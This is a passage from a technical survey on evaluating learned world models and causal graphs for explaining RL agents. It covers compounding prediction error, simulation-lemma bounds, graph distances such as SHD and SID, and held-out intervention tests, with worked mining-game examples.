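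A prediction can resemble the true next state and still break the rules of the game. *One Life to Learn* (2025) tested models of a survival game with randomly moving zombies and more than 100 entries in its state. It measured edit distance, the number of elementary changes needed to turn the predicted state into the true one, and how often the model gave the true next state a higher probability than altered versions that break a rule, such as one where a tool is crafted without the materials. One method had an edit distance of 10.6, compared with 121.5 for a random model, but it ranked the true state first only 10.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the random model. The best method ranked it first 18.7% of the time. The comparison did not include a baseline that predicts no change, which would presumably have had a low edit distance, since most entries stay the same from one step to the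 next.

### What an average can hide

A single error score for the whole state averages over its variables, and the variables with the largest numbers dominate the score. Suppose a StarCraft II model is wrong by 10 units of money and 2 barracks. The squared errors are 100 and 4, so the barracks contribute under 4% of the total, even if the explanation is about barracks. Each variable that an explanation cites therefore needs its own score.

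Averaging over situations causes the same problem. In one of Bai and Xiong's tasks, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The bottom bar of the T receives 87% of the contacts in the held-out data, but the agent rotates the block by pushing on the rarely touched side faces. Planning succeeded 45.9% of the time when a language model revised the program using an error pooled over all contacts, and 80.0% of the time when the error weighted every face equally.

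Their simulated robot arm shows that a missing rule can barely change the error on held-out data. Two fitted programs contained the same law of motion with nearly the same constants, but only one limited how far the elbow could bend. The recorded arm rarely reached that limit, so the programs' errors barely differed. Adding the limit to the program that lacked it made planning as successful as with the true simulator, while removing it from the other lowered success to 82.8%. An explanation of why the arm stopped bending would also need this rule.

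### When a model runs on its own predictions

Each one-step test starts from a true state. To trace a causal chain several steps ahead, however, the model has to use its own output as the next input, so its errors accumulate.

How fast they accumulate depends on the dynamics. Suppose the model adds an error of at most ε at each step, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by a factor of at most L. After T steps the error is at most

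ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, this comes to about 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1, and 11.6 for L = 1.1. In the mining game, money carries over in full, so L = 1. A model that predicts 5.1 units from each of 12 workers instead of 5 overestimates money by 1.2 after one step and by 120 after 100 steps. If the player hires whenever money exceeds 500, the predicted money will pass 500 too early, and from then on the predicted number of workers will also be wrong.

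When each predicted step is either right or wrong, with probability ε of a mistake, the chance that t steps in a row are all correct is about (1 − ε)ᵗ. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why long predictions fail. A model that is right on 95% of steps has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but in practice they cluster in particular kinds of state, so some runs will do much better than this and others much worse.

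Multi-step error also needs a baseline. For the robot arm, some of Bai and Xiong's candidate programs moved the fingertip directly in horizontal and vertical coordinates and ignored the rotating joints. Fitting the best of these programs shrank its response to actions almost to zero, because with the wrong law, predicting almost no movement kept the error lowest. A causal graph drawn from that program would show the motors having almost no effect on the fingertip.

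### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma converts one-step errors into a bound on the error in a policy's value, its expected total of discounted rewards. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the original version under these assumptions:

- The simulator and the model share the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and the same policy runs in both.
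- All rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- In every state, the predicted reward is within ε_R of the true one.
- In every state, the predicted distribution over next states is within ε_T of the true one in L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability and ranges from 0 to 2.

Then for every starting state,

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

where V is the policy's value in the simulator and V̂ its value in the model.

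If rewards are exact, γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.01, the largest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An L1 distance of 0.01 means the model misplaces at most 0.005 of the probability, because L1 distance counts probability moved between states twice. Being in the wrong state can change the value from the next step onward by at most 100, so each step contributes at most 0.005 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.495. The discount weights over all steps sum to 100, so the bound is 49.5.

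*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma in a form that gives the same number. Authors who measure transition error in total variation, which is half the L1 distance, leave out the 2 in the denominator. A total variation error of 0.01 gives a bound of 99.

Lobel and Parr point out that the original lemma overcounts, because it lets the model misplace the same probability again at every step. Their tighter bound is

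|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

| L1 transition error | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

Both columns assume exact rewards and γ = 0.99. The original bound exceeds the largest possible value once the error passes about 0.02, so it is uninformative beyond that point.

The tight bound cannot be improved without extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly. In the true environment, an agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, for a total value of 100. In the model, the agent has a 0.005 probability per step of moving to a state that gives no reward. This small error in the transition probabilities lowers the predicted value by about a third, to 66.9.

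The lemma suits environments with a modest number of discrete states. In a deterministic simulator with numerical variables it is nearly useless, because two definite predictions that differ at all have an L1 distance of 2, whether the model is off by one coin or a million. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a bound for deterministic dynamics that uses the size of the error instead:

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γ L_r (1 + L_π) ε_dyn / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π)))

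Here J and Ĵ are the policy's value in the simulator and in the model, ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in reward and next state, and L_f, L_r and L_π limit how strongly the next state, the reward and the policy's action respond to small changes in their inputs. The bound requires γ L_f (1 + L_π) < 1. In the mining game L_f is at least 1, so with γ = 0.99 the condition holds only if the policy barely responds to the state. A player who hires as soon as money passes 500 violates it, because one extra coin can change whether the player hires.

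### Errors in predicted rewards

The lemma shows that reward errors affect a policy's value less than transition errors do. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 at every step changes the value by at most 1 out of 100. Reward errors still need to be measured separately, because explanations usually end in a reward. A model can also predict rewards well but get the dynamics wrong, as researchers found with TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model.

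A model can predict the total reward correctly even if it has learned the wrong values for the terms that make it up. Suppose each worker in the mine brings in 5 units and needs 1 in upkeep, but a model has learned an income of 6 and an upkeep of 2. The model predicts the correct reward, 4 per worker, for any number of workers. But an explanation based on the learned income would be off by 20%, and one based on the learned upkeep would be off by a factor of two. If the simulator computes its reward from separate terms, the error in each term should be measured separately.

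Conversely, two reward functions can differ numerically but rank all policies identically. The standard example is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Over an infinite run these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

In the original mining game, let Φ be 10 times the number of workers, with a cap on the workforce well above 12, and let γ = 0.9. At 12 workers, the simulator gives a reward of 60 whatever the player does. The shaped reward is 57 for hiring, 48 for holding and 39 for dismissing. Both reward functions have the same optimal policies, but under the shaped one hiring appears to increase the immediate reward, which it doesn't do in the simulator.

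Adam Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, 2020) to ignore differences between reward functions that come only from shaping and positive scaling. It converts each of two reward functions to a standard form that removes the shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between them over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for functions that differ only in these ways and 1 for exact opposites. The chosen distribution may include transitions that the environment could never produce. A later distance, DARD (2022), uses a model of the transitions to avoid most of these. The STARC family of distances (2023) has bounds on how much a policy loses if it is optimised for the wrong reward function.

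These distances are useful for predicting which policies a reward function will favour, but they miss differences that matter when checking an explanation. EPIC, for example, would give the two mining rewards a distance of 0. A simulator lets one compare the immediate rewards directly.

### Good enough for planning, too poor for explaining

A model used for planning only needs to be right about whatever affects the choice between policies. The principle of value equivalence makes this precise. A Bellman update computes the value of a state as the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, E[R + γv(s′)]. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions v if they produce the same updates for every policy and value function in the set, so fewer models qualify as the set grows. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*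 (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper about robots and similar agents, builds on this principle.

In the mining game, a model could keep money constant while updating the number of workers by the true rule and setting the reward to 5 × workers. For any policy that ignores money, the value of a state depends only on the workers, so this model is value equivalent to the simulator, and a planner using it will always find the best such policy. But the model also implies that workers have no effect on money, which breaks the causal chain from hiring through workers and money to reward. The planner's results don't reveal this error.

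Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a compact model may control a robot efficiently while hiding the physical structure that people need to inspect. Success at planning is good evidence that a model is accurate about the quantities that decide the plan, but not about other quantities that an explanation may mention.

### Whose actions generated the test data

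Every average error depends on how often each state and action occurs in the test data, and the policy that generated the data determines those frequencies. Yu, Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may have a low error under the logging policy and a high one under another policy. For example, the model money′ = money + 60 is exact on the mining log, but its error is 30 per step if the test policy keeps 6 workers and 40 if it keeps 20.

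The same dependence appears in the theory. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the error in a policy's value as a discounted sum of one-step errors, weighted by how often that policy visits each state and action. If the one-step errors are measured only on logged data, a bound on the value error needs another term for the divergence between the logging policy and the policy of interest, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

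The most demanding test policy is often one optimised inside the model, because optimisation favours actions whose value the model overestimates. Yu, Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the exploitability gap, which is the value that the model predicts for such a policy minus the value it achieves in the real environment. For example, with the other false equation, money′ = money + 10 × workers − 60, the model predicts an undiscounted gain of 600 over 10 steps for the logged policy, which matches the simulator. For a policy optimised in the model, which hires at every step, the model predicts a gain of 1,050 but the actual gain in the simulator is 825, so the gap is 225. Among roughly forty recent works that use world models to evaluate or improve policies, Yu, Zhang and colleagues found essentially none that reported this gap.

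The relevant policies for testing an explanation are the ones it compares. If the explanation is about why the agent hired instead of holding, the model needs testing on what follows each action, including the one the agent never takes.

### World models written as code

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly asked language models to write the transition function as a program. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the main advantage is that the language model writes the code once and a computer runs it, so predictions are reproducible and people can inspect the rules. Researchers usually score these programs by one-step accuracy. For example, *Mind-Studio* (2026) keeps the candidate program that best predicts the next state on held-out records, and *CASSANDRA* (2026) uses transition prediction error to guide revisions of the code.

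A model can score perfectly on such a test and still lack a rule that decides games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a small chess-like game in which the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. That rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players but roughly half of those between competent ones. A program without the rule agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the states its planner visited, but the planner scored 0.404 per game against an opponent using the true rules, compared with 0.495 in an even match.

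If a rule shows up in a fraction r of test games, the chance that N independent games all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. With r = 0.0253 and the 40 games used here, that chance is 36%. Reducing it below 1% takes 180 games, or about 4,600 for a rule that shows up once in a thousand games. When a language model wrote 20 programs from a rulebook that omitted the rule, 9 passed the accuracy test, and none of those 9 was tested on a game that the rule decided.

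Choosing better test games can expose errors with far less testing than adding more games. In a second game, Aguilar Martín built a program that misrepresented what a player can infer from hidden information. It passed 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games. Replacing one of those games with one played by a competent planner exposed 4 errors.

Schwoebel and colleagues found the same weakness with a memoriser, which looks up the most similar recorded transition and copies its result. In a toy simulation of a software team, it predicted all 8 complete runs perfectly when the test actions came from the policy that had generated its data. It scored 30% on a set of probes covering every branch of the rules. A neural network trained on the same 10,000 transitions scored 50% on the probes, and 0% when all the quantities were ten times larger. A program that a language model wrote from the rules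 scored 100% on both tests.

That comparison favours the program, which had the rules in writing. The team, led by the company behind the software used to build these worlds, repeated the test with only recorded transitions. The language model's program then scored 43% at both scales. It had missed a rule that the number of bugs grows with accumulated technical debt, divided by some number and rounded down. Random actions rarely build up enough debt to reveal that number. Larger language models did no better. When the researchers chose actions to distinguish between 108 candidate rules, they found the right one after 11 transitions on average. With random actions, they never found it in two of the five cases.

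Code has a clear advantage for explanation because a reader can see the branches and write a test for each. Automatic checks that the program runs and respects stated constraints are much weaker than such tests. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a small language model, their checks accepted every program, but none was right on every branch.

### What an R² of 0.999 supports

In Study E, the last experiment in their survey, da Costa Cunha and colleagues use high prediction scores to support causal explanations. They trained agents on CartPole, where a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, and on the lunar lander game. They also fitted a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. Its R² was 0.999 on CartPole and 0.988 on the lander, though the caption of the lander's plot repeats the CartPole figures. They conclude that the model can reliably predict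 what would happen if the agent took a different action.

The study doesn't report a baseline that predicts no change from one step to the next. Each CartPole step covers 0.02 seconds, so the cart's position and the pole's angle barely change, and that baseline would predict them very well. The two velocities respond more strongly to each push, so they are a better test of the model, but the study gives only one R² for each game.

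The explanations are importance scores. A state variable's importance is the average size of ∂s′/∂sᵢ, which measures how much the predicted next state changes when that variable changes slightly. The pole's angle scored highest in CartPole. Horizontal position scored highest in the lander game, which the authors attribute to the need to line up with the landing pad. But the formula includes neither the policy nor the reward, so the scores cannot show what matters to the agent's decisions. The lander result is strange even as a description of the dynamics, because horizontal position affects little besides its own next value while the lander is in the air.

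Da Costa Cunha and colleagues also report that the scores vary 82% less between similar states than random scores do. Their random baseline has a variance of about 0.075, close to the 0.083 expected from numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so almost any systematic method would beat it. A method that named the same variable every time would have a variance of zero, even if that variable were wrong.

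An R² of 0.999 is good evidence that the network predicts most of the variation in the next state, one step ahead, for states and actions like those in the test data. Claims about what would have happened under a different action need separate error measurements. These are easy to obtain in CartPole by restoring a recorded state, pushing the cart the other way and comparing the result with the prediction.

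## Comparing the learned causal graph with the true one

A learned model can predict well even if some arrows in its causal graph are wrong, so the causal chains drawn from it can be wrong too. In a simulator, we can check the arrows directly because the program determines which variables depend on which. This check requires the true graph and a score for how much the learned graph differs from it.

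### Getting the true graph from a simulator

For a short program, such as the vacuum world, reading the code is enough to find the true causal graph. *To do or not to do* (2021) tested causal discovery on a simulated smart home partly because the simulator's code contains the true interactions.

For a longer program, it is easier to run a step twice from the same saved state, with the same action and random draws, but with one variable changed in the second run. The true graph has an arrow from the changed variable to any variable whose next value differs between the runs. *CAMO* (2026) uses such paired runs to find the direction of arrows in simulated societies of language-model agents.

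A single difference in the outcome is enough to establish an arrow, but an arrow may exist even if many tests show no difference. In StarCraft II, for example, only the first supply depot affects whether the player can build barracks, so tests that only add later depots would miss that arrow. The test therefore has to cover many states and several sizes of change.

Some physics simulators can also compute derivatives, which test all the variables together. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) computed the Jacobian for simulated robots. This is a table of the derivatives ∂s′ⱼ/∂sᵢ, with one entry for each possible arrow from a current state variable to a next-state variable. A non-zero entry means that s′ⱼ depends on sᵢ. A zero at one state doesn't rule out an arrow, since the derivative of s² is zero at s = 0, but a zero at every state does.

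### Why the time step and the state matter

In the mining game, hiring changes the number of workers at the next step and the money only at the step after that. A graph of single steps has no arrow from hiring to money, but a graph of two-step intervals does. Both graphs are correct, so the learned graph and the true one must use the same interval. In the smart-home experiments, the researchers set a variable, waited, and recorded what had changed. They chose the wait by hand to give the house time to settle. A long wait also allows indirect effects to appear, such as a fan switching on because a heater has warmed the room.

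The state matters most when objects interact only on contact. In one of Pandaram and colleagues' tasks, a robot finger turns an object. In the sequence they illustrate, half the Jacobian entries are zero while the finger moves freely, and none are zero while it pushes the object. An overall graph, with an arrow for any dependence that ever occurs, would have the same problem as with the locked door, because it would link the finger to the object even when the two are apart.

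The alternative is to extract a separate true graph at every step, as *ELDEN* (2023) does. In its three test environments, at most 3% of the possible dependencies were active at any time, so a model that never predicted an interaction would be at least 97% accurate. *ELDEN* therefore reports F1, defined below, and a measure of how well each method ranks active dependencies above inactive ones. *Causal Process Models* addresses the same problem by separately scoring the steps in which an interaction occurs.

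### Scoring a small graph

Precision is the fraction of learned arrows that are true, and recall is the fraction of true arrows that the method found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of pairs of variables whose connection differs between the two graphs. Each missing, extra or reversed arrow adds 1, although some authors count a reversal as 2.

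Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed a score based on what people use a graph for. Given logged data, a graph implies a formula for the effect of setting x on another variable y:

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | x, pa) p(pa)

where pa stands for the values of x's parents in the graph, and the sum runs over those values. If y is itself one of the parents, the graph implies that setting x leaves y alone. SID is the number of ordered pairs (x, y) for which the learned graph's formula can give the wrong answer, even with unlimited data.

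Take four variables from StarCraft: workers (W), supply depots (S), barracks (B) and army units (A). Suppose the true graph is

W → S, W → B, S → A, B → A

and the learned graph misses S → A and reverses W → B:

W → S, B → W, B → A

| Score | Missing arrow only | Reversed arrow only | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Recall | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
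| SHD | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SID (out of 12) | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The reversed arrow causes more errors because it leaves barracks with no parents in the learned graph. The formula therefore doesn't adjust for workers, and all three effects of setting barracks are wrong. The effects of workers on barracks and on units are also wrong, because the graph treats barracks as a cause of workers.

The two pairs that SID adds for the missing arrow are the effects of army units on depots and on workers, which should be zero. SID treats the effect of depots on units as correct because the formula estimates it from the data and never uses the arrow. Yet anyone reading the learned graph would conclude that depots have no effect on army units. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) instead applies a penalty calculated from data whenever only one of the two graphs has a directed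 path between the variables.

SID also does not count extra arrows as errors. Peters and Bühlmann prove that it is zero exactly when the learned graph contains every true arrow, even if it contains false ones too. In their five-variable example, a graph with one extra arrow and a graph with one reversed arrow both have an SHD of 1, but their SIDs are 0 and 8. Peters and Bühlmann suggest reporting the difference in the number of arrows alongside SID.

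Peters and Bühlmann's simulations show how much the choice of score can matter. The PC algorithm, a standard method based on independence tests, leaves some arrows without a direction. With five variables and 100 records, a random graph had a better (lower) SID than PC's least favourable set of directions in 77 of 100 trials, but a better SHD in only 8. They take this as a sign that PC is better at finding which variables are linked than which way the arrows point.

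Reversed arrows are a risk mainly when the graph's variables all belong to the same time step, as in this example. When every arrow runs from one time step to the next, the only possible errors are missing and extra arrows, so precision and recall describe them well.

### Yu and colleagues' recovery test

Yu and colleagues checked their method in an environment that they built for the purpose, with known equations. It has four actions, numbered 0 to 3, and five state variables:

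- x₁′ = x₁ + noise with an average of 1
- x₂′ = x₁ + noise under action 0, and x₂ + noise otherwise
- x₃′ = x₃ + noise, plus x₁ under action 0, x₂ under action 1, 5 under action 2 or 10 under action 3
- x₄′ = 0.1x₃ + 0.9x₄ + noise
- τ′ = τ + 10, 20, 5 or 5, depending on the action

The equations are meant to mislead a neural network. For example, x₁ and τ both rise over time, so they are strongly correlated, although neither affects the other.

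The method has to identify which variables matter under each action. Independence tests followed by attention weights, as described earlier, recovered these dependencies with 99.3% accuracy. Running the tests separately on the data for each action gave 97.0%. Attention alone, with every input allowed as a parent, gave 90.0%.

The gaps between these percentages look larger when compared with a baseline. There are 25 possible arrows between state variables under each action, or 100 in all, and the equations contain 26 of them. If accuracy is the share of those 100 classified correctly, a graph with no arrows scores 74%. By the same measure, attention alone makes 10 mistakes, compared with 3 for separate tests and fewer than 1 on average for the full method. If all 10 were arrows that the equations don't contain, they would make up more than a quarter of the arrows that attention found.

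The result is good evidence that the independence tests remove false arrows caused by shared trends, but much weaker evidence about the StarCraft graph. The test environment has only five variables, all recorded, and their noise terms are independent, as the method's proof requires. It also doesn't reproduce the poor coverage that probably hid the effect of workers on money in StarCraft. Yu and colleagues give no recovery score for StarCraft or the lunar lander.

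### Environments with a chosen graph

*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced two families of small worlds, shown as images, for this kind of test. In the physics worlds, heavier blocks push lighter ones. In the chemistry worlds, changing one object's colour can change the colours of others, according to a graph that the experimenter chooses.

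Ke and colleagues didn't use graph distances, because many of the networks they wanted to compare don't learn an explicit graph. Testing every intervention in every state would have taken too long, so they measured how well each model predicted the results of random actions and how often an agent using the model reached a goal. The two measures often disagreed. In the physics worlds, most models were fairly good at picking out the correct next state, but most agents did only slightly better than random at reaching goals, especially with more objects.

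Later work did compare learned graphs with the true ones in these worlds. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) did so for the chemistry worlds. In the densest one, a rival method that penalises arrows had many more missing and false arrows than the paper's own method. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) repeated the comparison with a newer method. Zhao and colleagues made the true graph change with the state.

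Ding and colleagues learned graphs from images in eight settings, with SHDs from 0 to 9. An SHD means little without the size of the graph. Their balance task has five variables, which form ten pairs, so its SHD of 6 means that most pairs were wrong. In an artificial simulator, *InfluenceField* (2026) found that recovery depended on how many variables the interventions covered, from near chance with none to nearly exact with all of them.

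### When the true graph has few missing arrows

Many methods assume that each variable depends on only a few others. This makes learning easier and the graph easier to read. Pandaram and colleagues tested the assumption on eight standard robot tasks. For each task they trained an expert policy, added noise to its actions, and computed the Jacobian at every step.

In four of the eight tasks, every entry of the state Jacobian was nonzero at some point. In the other four, 5% to 19% of entries were always zero. In all eight, every action variable affected every next state variable at some point. Zeros were often temporary, as with the finger, and tended to last several steps before contact began or ended.

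The true graphs could be even denser, because an entry that was zero in these runs might not be zero elsewhere. But even a derivative as small as 10⁻¹² counted as an arrow. In the textbook equations for a cart balancing a pole on an endless track, the cart's position has no effect on the cart's velocity or the pole's angular velocity. Yet none of the 16 entries for that task was always zero. The cart may sometimes have reached the end of its track, or some entries may have been rounding errors.

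A method that always produces a sparse graph would therefore leave out real dependencies in most of these tasks. That is acceptable if the omitted effects are weak and the explanation makes clear that it includes only strong ones. But a short list of parents does not by itself show that a graph is accurate. Pandaram and colleagues point out that evidence for sparse methods comes mostly from artificial environments, some with immovable objects, which guarantee that the true graph lacks some arrows.

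Their result may not apply to every simulator. Their state variables describe connected moving parts, which push and pull on one another almost all the time. A strategy game whose state is summarised by six counts could well have a sparser graph.

### Graph distance and the size of effects

SHD and SID give a strong dependence the same weight as a weak one. Garant and Jensen (2016), in *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions*, argue that this makes them poor guides to how well a model predicts interventions. In their example, V₁ and V₂ are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and

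V₃ = V₁ + 0.1V₂ + noise

One model leaves out the arrow from V₁ and another leaves out the arrow from V₂. Both have an SHD of 1 and an SID of 1. Garant and Jensen compared the predicted and true distributions of V₃ by total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Setting V₁ to 2 gives an error of 0.68 in the first model. Setting V₂ to 2 gives an error of only 0.08 in the second. (Averaging such errors over many interventions gives an interventional distance.)

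They then tested the idea on three real software systems: the Java Development Kit, the Postgres database and web requests over HTTP. They ran each program or query under every combination of settings, which revealed the true effects. Next they damaged the correct graph by either drawing arrows from one setting to every outcome or removing all the arrows from that setting. The table gives the median scores.

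| System | Damage | SHD | SID | Total variation, summed over effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Extra arrows | 3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Java | Missing arrows | 2 | 5 | 0.41 |
| Postgres | Extra arrows | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Postgres | Missing arrows | 4 | 6 | 0.35 |
| HTTP | Extra arrows | 2 | 0 | 0.06 |
| HTTP | Missing arrows | 3 | 6 | 0.25 |

For Java, SHD ranks the graphs with extra arrows as worse, although their predictions were much better. SID does not penalize extra arrows, but they did some harm, particularly for Java, which had the least data. Unnecessary inputs make a fitted equation's estimates noisier.

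The choice of measure also changed which learning algorithm looked best. On artificial data from random graphs with 14 variables, GES consistently predicted the effects of interventions most accurately of the three algorithms, but it did not score best on either SHD or SID. When Garant and Jensen weakened the dependencies in the data, the graph scores got worse while the predictions improved, because weak arrows are hard to find but omitting them has little effect on the predictions.

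Similarly, in Ding and colleagues' results for the balance task, a rival method learned a better graph than theirs but predicted the effects of interventions less accurately. Its SHD was 4, against 6 for their method, but its normalised prediction error was about 0.104, against 0.002. The comparison is loose because the methods represent the variables differently and the errors exclude any interventions that a model could not process.

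### Why an explanation still needs correct arrows

Garant and Jensen's argument is convincing for graphs used to estimate effects, but an explanation also depends on whether the arrows it cites are correct. Extra arrows do little harm to predictions when there is plenty of data, because fitting can give the unnecessary inputs almost no weight. But an explanation that cites an extra arrow is false however well the equation predicts. For example, an explanation from Yu and colleagues' attention-only model gave the game time as a cause of the number of depots.

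Pandaram and colleagues' experiments with neural networks also show why accurate prediction is not enough. They trained networks to predict the robots' next states, then counted the zeros in the networks' Jacobians. The networks had several orders of magnitude fewer zeros than the simulator. Training them to also match the true derivatives produced more zeros, though still far too few, and barely changed the prediction error. Smooth networks rarely produce exact zeros, so many of the surplus dependencies may be tiny, but the prediction error gave almost no indication of how many there were.

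It helps to score the strength of arrows as well as their presence. *InfluenceField* compared its learned graph with the measured effect of intervening at each location in its simulator. The rank correlation was 0.74, and the two agreed on direction 82% of the time. Overall agreement was reasonable, but an explanation that relied on any of the other 18% of arrows would get the direction wrong.

The arrows that an explanation uses need individual checks. Yu and colleagues' StarCraft model has seven inputs and six outputs, so there are 42 possible arrows. Missing the arrow from workers to money lowers the graph's accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, but any good explanation of why the agent builds workers needs that arrow.

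## Held-out intervention tests

A causal model predicts the effect of every intervention on its variables, including interventions that nobody has tried. A held-out intervention test compares some of these predictions with what happens in the simulator, using only interventions that were not used to fit the model. These tests can reveal two kinds of error that other measures can miss. Prediction error on logged data can be low even when the model has only learned correlations produced by the policy's behavior, and graph scores such as structural Hamming distance (SHD) don't measure how large each effect is.

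### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Name the outcome variables, the interventions and the time span. These should come from the explanation under test. If the explanation is that the agent built barracks to get marines, the test should set the number of barracks and count the marines several steps later.
2. Reserve some interventions before fitting. Their results must not influence the choice of model or its settings.
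3. Restore a saved state in the simulator, change only the chosen variable, and give the model the same state.
4. Run the simulator and the model for the same number of steps with the same list of actions. If outcomes are random, repeat the runs many times.
5. Compare the two distributions of outcomes, using a threshold for failure chosen in advance.

The tester also has to decide whether to set the variable once or hold it at the chosen value throughout. Suppose the player in the mining game dismisses one worker per step whenever there are more than 12. If we set workers to 20 once, the player gradually undoes the change, and the mine brings in 780 over ten steps. If we reset workers to 20 at every step, it brings in 1,000. Either intervention is legitimate, but the test has to apply the same one to the model and the simulator.

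### The test in the mining game

The mining log contains only steps with 12 workers, and several false equations fit it perfectly. The table shows the income in one step under three interventions.

| Intervention | Simulator | Model: money + 60 | Model: money + 10 × workers − 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(workers = 6) | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| do(workers = 12) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| do(workers = 20) | 100 | 60 | 140 |

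A single run with 20 workers is enough to reject the model that always adds 60. The simulator gives 100, so the model is wrong by 40.

What an intervention test reveals depends on the value chosen as well as the variable. Intervening to set workers to 12, for example, reveals nothing here. Garant and Jensen set each variable to one fixed value and thought trying more values was unlikely to be worthwhile. That may be reasonable for software settings that are either on or off. For a count like workers, a wrong equation can easily give the right answer at the one value tested.

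### Interventional distance

To summarise many interventions in one number, Peyrard and West (2020), in *A Ladder of Causal Distances*, define the interventional distance between two causal models. With M for the learned model and S for the simulator, it is

ID(M, S) = E_{I∼μ} E_{i∼P_I} [ D( P_M(x | do(I = i)), P_S(x | do(I = i)) ) ]

Here I is the variable we set, μ gives the weight of each variable, and P_I is the distribution from which we draw the value i. The outcomes x are the values of all the variables, and D is a distance between two probability distributions. Peyrard and West also include the empty intervention, which changes nothing, to compare the models' ordinary behaviour.

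The choice of D matters because total variation, which Garant and Jensen used, is 1 for any two distributions that don't overlap. In the mining game, a model would therefore get the same score for an error of 1 unit as for an error of 40. Peyrard and West's experiments use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For two definite values, it is the difference between them.

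The Wasserstein distance also shows errors that a comparison of averages would not. In the mine with rich and poor seams, for example, a model that always predicts 50 for ten workers has the right average, but its Wasserstein distance from the simulator's outputs of 80 or 20 is 30.

Suppose we score the model money + 60 only on income, and set workers to 6, 12 or 20 with equal probability. The interventional distance is (30 + 0 + 40)/3, or about 23.3. If we set workers to 11, 12 or 13 instead, the distance falls to 3.3 for the same model. Giving half the weight to the empty intervention halves either figure, because the model makes no error when nobody intervenes. We therefore can't interpret an interventional distance without the list of interventions and their weights. Variables with large values can also dominate the distance, so Peyrard and West's software has an option to rescale each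 variable first.

Under standard assumptions, an interventional distance of zero implies that two models have the same graph, but models with the same graph can have a large interventional distance. In Peyrard and West's example, A is the daily dose of a drug and B is the improvement in life expectancy. One model has B = A + noise and the other has B = −A + noise. Both graphs have the single arrow A → B, so SHD and SID are zero. If doses vary little compared with the noise, the models' observational data also look almost identical. Yet setting a high dose raises life expectancy in the first model and lowers it in the second.

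Peyrard and West also compared 90 random pairs of models and found little correlation between interventional distance and SID. When they ranked causal discovery methods, the order depended on which score they used. They fitted the equations for every graph by the same method so that the ranking would reflect differences between the graphs. A test of a finished explanatory model should instead keep the model's own equations, since errors in them also affect the explanation.

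### Comparing two actions from the same state

Explanations of behaviour often compare actions, as in "the agent hired because hiring leads to more money than dismissing". Yu, Zhang and colleagues propose two measures for this. Interventional prediction error is the average distance between the predicted and actual outcomes of a chosen sequence of actions. The other measure takes two actions a and a′ from the same starting point and computes how far apart their outcomes are, once in the simulator and once in the model:

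Δ_S = d(outcome after a, outcome after a′)  in the simulator

Δ_M = d(outcome after a, outcome after a′)  in the model

In a good model, Δ_M should be close to Δ_S, and ranking pairs of actions by the size of Δ_M should give the same order as ranking them by the size of Δ_S.

One test in the mining game starts with 12 workers and compares hiring one with dismissing one, each followed by a hold. A change in workers takes effect one step later, so the comparison needs at least two steps. The table shows the money gained over two steps under the simulator's rule and three false rules, all of which fit the log.

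| Money added per step | Hire | Dismiss | Hire minus dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × workers (simulator) | 125 | 115 | +10 |
| 60 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 10 × workers − 60 | 130 | 110 | +20 |
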